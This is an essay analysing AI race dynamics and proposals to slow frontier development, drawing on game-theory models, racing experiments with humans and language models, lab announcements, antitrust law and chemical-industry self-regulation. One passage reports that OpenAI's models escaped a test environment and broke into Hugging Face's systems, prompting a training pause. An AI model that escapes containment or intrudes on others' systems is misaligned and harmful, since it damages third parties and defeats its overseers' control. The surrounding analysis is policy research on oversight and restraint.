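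A limit on capability closes a lead more directly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that stops at the safety threshold lets the follower catch up without adding danger. With the earlier hazard of 0.10 and discount rate of 0.2, a leader at the threshold waits voluntarily only if the follower is less than about two years of full-speed research behind. If the lead is larger, the wait is too long to be worthwhile, and the leader races on. A compulsory limit at the threshold would then bind only the leader until the follower drew level, after which it would bind both and prevent the follower from overtaking.

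Amodei's November 2026 proposal combines the 60-to-90-day wait between model generations with limits on capability. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes these limits as safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would cover only frontier companies and that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to ceilings on computing power.

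The definition of a frontier company could determine who gains. If a follower four months behind were exempt, a 90-day wait could shrink the leader's lead by up to three months with each generation. If the follower were covered too, the wait would delay both, and the follower would stay four months behind.

### What election spending limits suggest

Research on election campaigns also suggests that the effect of a cap depends on the kind of advantage the incumbent has. Otsubo (2012) ran an experiment in which the candidate who spends more wins, but the incumbent wins ties. In theory, tighter limits entrench the incumbent, because a challenger cannot outspend an incumbent who spends up to the limit. If both value the office at 4, the incumbent's predicted chance of winning rises from 50 percent without a limit to 88 percent with a limit of 2 and 97 percent with a limit of 1. Otsubo's results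 confirmed the predicted effect on who wins. Total spending also falls in this model, so a cap can reduce effort while entrenching the leader.

In a model by Pastine and Pastine (2011), spending limits help challengers only if the challengers use money more effectively than incumbents do. In *Money and Politics*, Avis, Ferraz and colleagues studied a reform that limited spending in Brazilian mayoral elections. Stricter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made sitting mayors less likely to win re-election.

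Leading AI companies have more chips than their challengers and a head start in models and customers. A limit on how much computing power companies use for research would reduce the advantage of having more chips, but the head start would remain. A challenger might need more computing power than the limit allows to overcome it.

### Fixed costs of compliance

Townhall's column also argues that audits are fixed costs, which a large company can easily absorb and a startup cannot. This objection applies even if the cap alone would narrow the lead. Suppose a rule in the unequal version of the worked example combines a cap of 0.8 with paperwork that costs each developer that stays in the race 0.5. The weaker developer then does slightly better by leaving the race, and the stronger one gets 1.34, compared with 0.66 under the cap alone and 0.88 in a free race.

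The stronger developer would gain even more, 1.50, from the paperwork without any cap. A leader that wanted only protection from competitors should therefore ask for expensive paperwork and no speed limit. Amodei has asked for speed limits as well as audits, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that he wants only this protection. But he may also expect the limits to preserve his company's lead.

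In this example, the rule that drives out the weaker developer also makes the race safer. Total speed falls from 1.37 under the cap alone to 0.8, because only one developer remains. The example leaves out what customers would lose to a monopoly. A rule can therefore reduce the danger and protect an incumbent at once, so evidence of one effect is not evidence against the other.

The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which would be about 40 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold in the California and New York laws. A smaller company might need a much cheaper evaluation, but its burden would be the same only if the fee fell in proportion to revenue.

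Exempting companies outside the frontier, as Amodei proposes, would spare startups this cost. It would also partly answer Sacks, who objected in the statement reprinted by Townhall to evaluators policing competitors that are not at the frontier. But a growing company would then face the full cost just as it became a serious rival to the leaders. Phasing in the requirements, or funding evaluations with a levy proportional to revenue, would make that sudden increase smaller.

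## Evidence from experiments, AI companies and other industries

Models of AI races are based on assumed payoffs, and their predictions differ on whether a developer speeds up or slows down when its rival holds back. Experiments can test what real people do in that situation. AI companies also had several occasions to slow down in 2026, and their choices give some idea of how much restraint they will accept on their own. There is much less evidence on enforcement, and the best of it comes from the chemical industry.

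### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a July 2026 paper, reports an experiment that paired strangers online and had each play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each player also earned 1 point per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players didn't know which round would be the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

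Only players who won or tied risked losing their points. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing them all, depending on their group. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved that chance. The researchers recruited 471 people, and 340 finished.

The rules imply the following expected earnings, in points, for a player in a nine-round race where each side makes the same choice throughout.

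| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two players who both choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who both choose Safe. At 60 and 90 percent, the table looks like a trust dilemma, but mutual caution is fragile unless each player expects the other to retaliate, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once in nine rounds wins 100 points at a risk of only 10 percent, even in the 90 percent group. That raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to 99.

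After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. They were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Participants' taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behavior.

The experiment gives little support to the claim that greater danger slows unrestricted developers. The 10 percent group looked less careful than the others, but the researchers added it months later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality and other personal characteristics, the groups no longer differed clearly.

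The rival's last choice mattered more. After a participant chose Safe, the odds that they would choose Unsafe next were about 80 percent higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the same round. Participants who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often. After both players chose Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third.

The paper takes its title from the effect of falling behind, but that finding is less certain than the response to the rival's last move, which appears in every version of the main analysis. The effect of falling behind is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.11) if the analysis leaves out each participant's first choice. After rounds in which both players chose Unsafe, the estimate reverses, with the player in front slightly more inclined to keep racing. Neither pattern was part of the researchers'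 original plan, and they did not assign the rivals' moves at random.

Speeds were therefore complements in this experiment, while in the worked example they are substitutes. The two results are compatible because a rival's speed discourages a developer in the worked example only by adding to the shared harm, and in the experiment one player's risk-taking never endangered the other. The finding moderately supports models in which a firm holds back if its rival does, but the experiment did not test whether people would still respond that way if a reckless rival could ruin them too.

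Nobody imposed a cap. Every participant faced a rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. If the researchers had removed the Unsafe option, each player in a nine-round race would have earned 59 points. Compared with always racing, that would be a large gain at a 60 or 90 percent risk and a loss of 2 points at a 10 percent risk, where a cap is stricter than the danger justifies. A more informative experiment would keep the option, fine some of the players who use it, and then lift the fine to see whether they stay cautious.

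### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

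GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but the rival's last move predicted little about what it would do next, whereas for humans that move was by far the best predictor. Claude Opus 5 responded to danger much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent.

The wording of the prompt could matter more than the payoffs. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very unwilling, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time. That model was not one of the seven, which may understand the game far better, but a model's choice in such a game does not necessarily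 reflect a strategy.

Two of the language models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither shows the steady increase that Gan's model predicts as labs join a race, but the payoffs per round also changed with the number of players, so the results don't isolate the effect of group size. The study includes no regulator and no harm to others. It is more useful as a warning against replacing human participants with language models than as evidence about how AI companies behave.

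### When AI companies held back alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

Theory supports part of this argument. In the worked example and in Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone loses position and achieves less than half of what a common rule would, but the total danger still falls. It would rise only if the developers that took over the lead were more careless than the one that gave it up, or sped up by more than it slowed down. Anthropic may well be right that some of its rivals are more careless. But as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, every lab might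 believe this about the others, and then all of them would keep going.

Felstead also recalls the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. He thinks this was because each lab doubted that the others would follow. Amodei gave another explanation in September 2026. He said a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. A lab that thought so would have ignored the letter even if it had trusted its rivals to pause.

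OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 after its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company can evidently slow down without a law when the danger comes from its own systems and it has just seen the damage. This fits the theory that a developer takes into account the harm to itself that its own speed adds. It does not show that a company would also slow down for a danger that is years away or that falls mostly on others.

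### Six weeks in November

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

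This is the clearest case so far of a leading developer slowing down without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so a company may hold back even when it hasn't committed to doing so. But the lack of a commitment affects how others respond, because in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm's caution slows its competitors only if they believe it will last, and Anthropic can end this delay whenever it likes.

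The AI Futures Project, in its December 2026 post "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'", estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay. The estimate agrees with the theory that one developer's restraint achieves little, but it comes from a model with more detailed assumptions, not from observations of what rivals did.

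Outsiders may also find it hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that its new products kept arriving on schedule. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, listing it among the risks to investors. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the disclosure makes it more credible that the company did delay something.

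Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a major index. The rise therefore can't show whether investors expected the delay to weaken the company's position. However, Amodei wrote in October that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

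A smaller decision in the same announcement allows a more direct comparison between voluntary and enforced restraint. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. It wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. The wait it proposes for everyone is about four to six times as long as the one it accepts alone, which is what the theory predicts of a developer that wants to slow down but fears falling behind. However, the proposal is only a stated preference, and Anthropic risks little by asking for a law that may never pass. The company also calls its own 14-day limit an experiment.

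### What spreads without a law

Some forms of restraint did spread. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman then announced that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic, and that a few such messages make those companies much more interested in the practices.

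This supports models in which one developer's caution encourages another's, but only for precautions that barely slow development. A lab can admit evaluators, for example, and continue its research at full pace. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds two doubts. Candidates may praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits. And since Amodei says that a company has more power to raise others' standards when it leads, the strategy gives Anthropic a reason to race for the lead.

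The employees who signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei among them, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

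The signatories admitted that no lab can easily slow down alone. Because they are rivals who agree on little else, this is good evidence that people inside the companies believe restraint would put them at a competitive disadvantage. It does not show whether the disadvantage is as large as they believe. Signing also did not set any of them back in the race, and Altman said, according to Axios, that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

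The White House accord of September 2026 turned part of this agreement into commitments, but not the part about pace. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process. The companies will also meet to set common safety standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method.

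Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six fierce competitors signed these terms, which don't limit how fast each can go, within weeks of Amodei's call for slower development. This is consistent with the theory that rivals can agree on precautions more easily than on speed. It may also reflect politics, since the president, who signed with them, had just rejected a slowdown.

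### Proposals for binding rules

Amodei asked for binding regulation before he asked for a limit on speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

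Such a rule applies only at release. It would reduce the reward for rushing an unsafe product to market, much like the minimum standard in Qi's model. But a lab could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, which is what most worries the signatories of the July statement. By November, Amodei's proposals covered training as well as release, with speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their own successors with little human involvement.

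The AI Futures Project's plan of August 2026 would limit risk directly. As Gan describes its domestic rules, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would cap it. In the project's worked example, such rules lower the risk from 75 percent at full speed, a figure Gan adopts, to about 40 percent. The 40 percent figure is also a judgment, and Gan uses it to set how productive safety research is in his own model, so his results aren't an independent check on it.

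A ceiling on risk lets a company with safer methods go faster, which gives it a reason to invest in safety. But it is much harder for the authority to enforce than a ceiling on speed. Inspectors can count chips, but two competent assessors might disagree widely about the chance that a model escapes control, and the company would have a strong incentive to prefer the lower estimate.

None of the main AI laws in force in early December 2026, including those of California and New York, limits how fast a company may develop AI. The EU's AI Act regulates how companies assess and manage the risks of their models. The US government's arrangement for reviewing frontier models, settled with the leading companies in August, is voluntary, and its details are not public (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

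The closest thing to an enforced limit was a set of government restrictions on model releases in the early summer. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases show that a government can hold back a frontier company at short notice. We can learn little from them about a common cap, because officials acted case by case with few published rules, and both companies could keep doing research.

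### The antitrust problem

Labs that want to slow down together without a law requiring it face a legal obstacle as well as a strategic one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically treat a few kinds as illegal, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

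Felstead examines several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a lab stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and other labs then pause work on similar models. The table lists his view of the legal risk beside what the theory implies about competition.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Disadvantage of restraint among the labs involved |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone whether to pause | Little | Remains |
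| Each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Intermediate | Falls if every lab signs |
| The labs agree with one another to pause | High | Falls while the agreement holds |
| A law requires every lab to pause | Largely disappears | Disappears if every lab complies |

Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating would make an agreement work, but they would also make it easier to prosecute because they help to prove that it exists and what its terms are. Arguing that the pause protects the public may not help. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of antitrust law.

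Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient toward a pause that prevents a catastrophe. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who need not follow the federal government's lead. These risks may stop labs from attempting a pause. Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

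Antitrust risk makes it harder to infer the labs' preferences from their behavior. The absence of a pause agreement could mean that each lab would cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma. It could also mean that the labs would keep an agreement but their lawyers won't let them sign one. In the second case, a law could work with little policing, because it would mainly permit the labs to do what they already wanted. Felstead still defends the suspicion behind antitrust law, so he wants a narrow exception with conditions that keep companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

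### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has tested voluntary rules for much longer. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. Every member had to adopt the codes, but for more than a decade no outsider certified that members followed them, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

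King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, comparing each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to join. After the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the program's reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

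*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reports a worse effect, using data from 1988 to 2001. After accounting for possible differences between companies that join and those that don't, the researchers estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

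These studies fairly strongly support the claim that a rule without enforcement produces no more restraint than companies would choose anyway. They can't show that an enforced version would have worked, since neither compares the program with a binding one. The chemical industry also differs greatly from AI, which limits how far the findings apply. A chemical company that cuts its emissions pays for equipment but does not lose a race, so restraint should be harder to sustain among AI developers. But a handful of AI labs can watch one another more easily than well over a hundred chemical companies could.

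Responsible Care worked better where its members themselves had more to lose. In a companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract less attention. The contrast fits the theory's distinction between harm that a developer bears and harm that it passes on. It also suggests that AI companies will police themselves better against embarrassing security failures than against a small chance of a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

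Sanctions seem to affect who joins as well as how members behave. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade-association programs. The forestry program, which could expel members that broke its rules, attracted companies that polluted less than their peers, whereas Responsible Care attracted heavier polluters. However, expulsion would be a weak threat to an AI lab that could keep racing outside the program.

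Government inspections can help companies keep voluntary promises even when the inspectors do not enforce those promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American facilities that had promised to audit their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Companies that make a promise only to escape punishment may never have meant to keep it. For the White House accord, the independence of the auditors therefore matters more than the number of signatures, and there is reason to doubt that a threat of legislation alone would make the signatories slow down.
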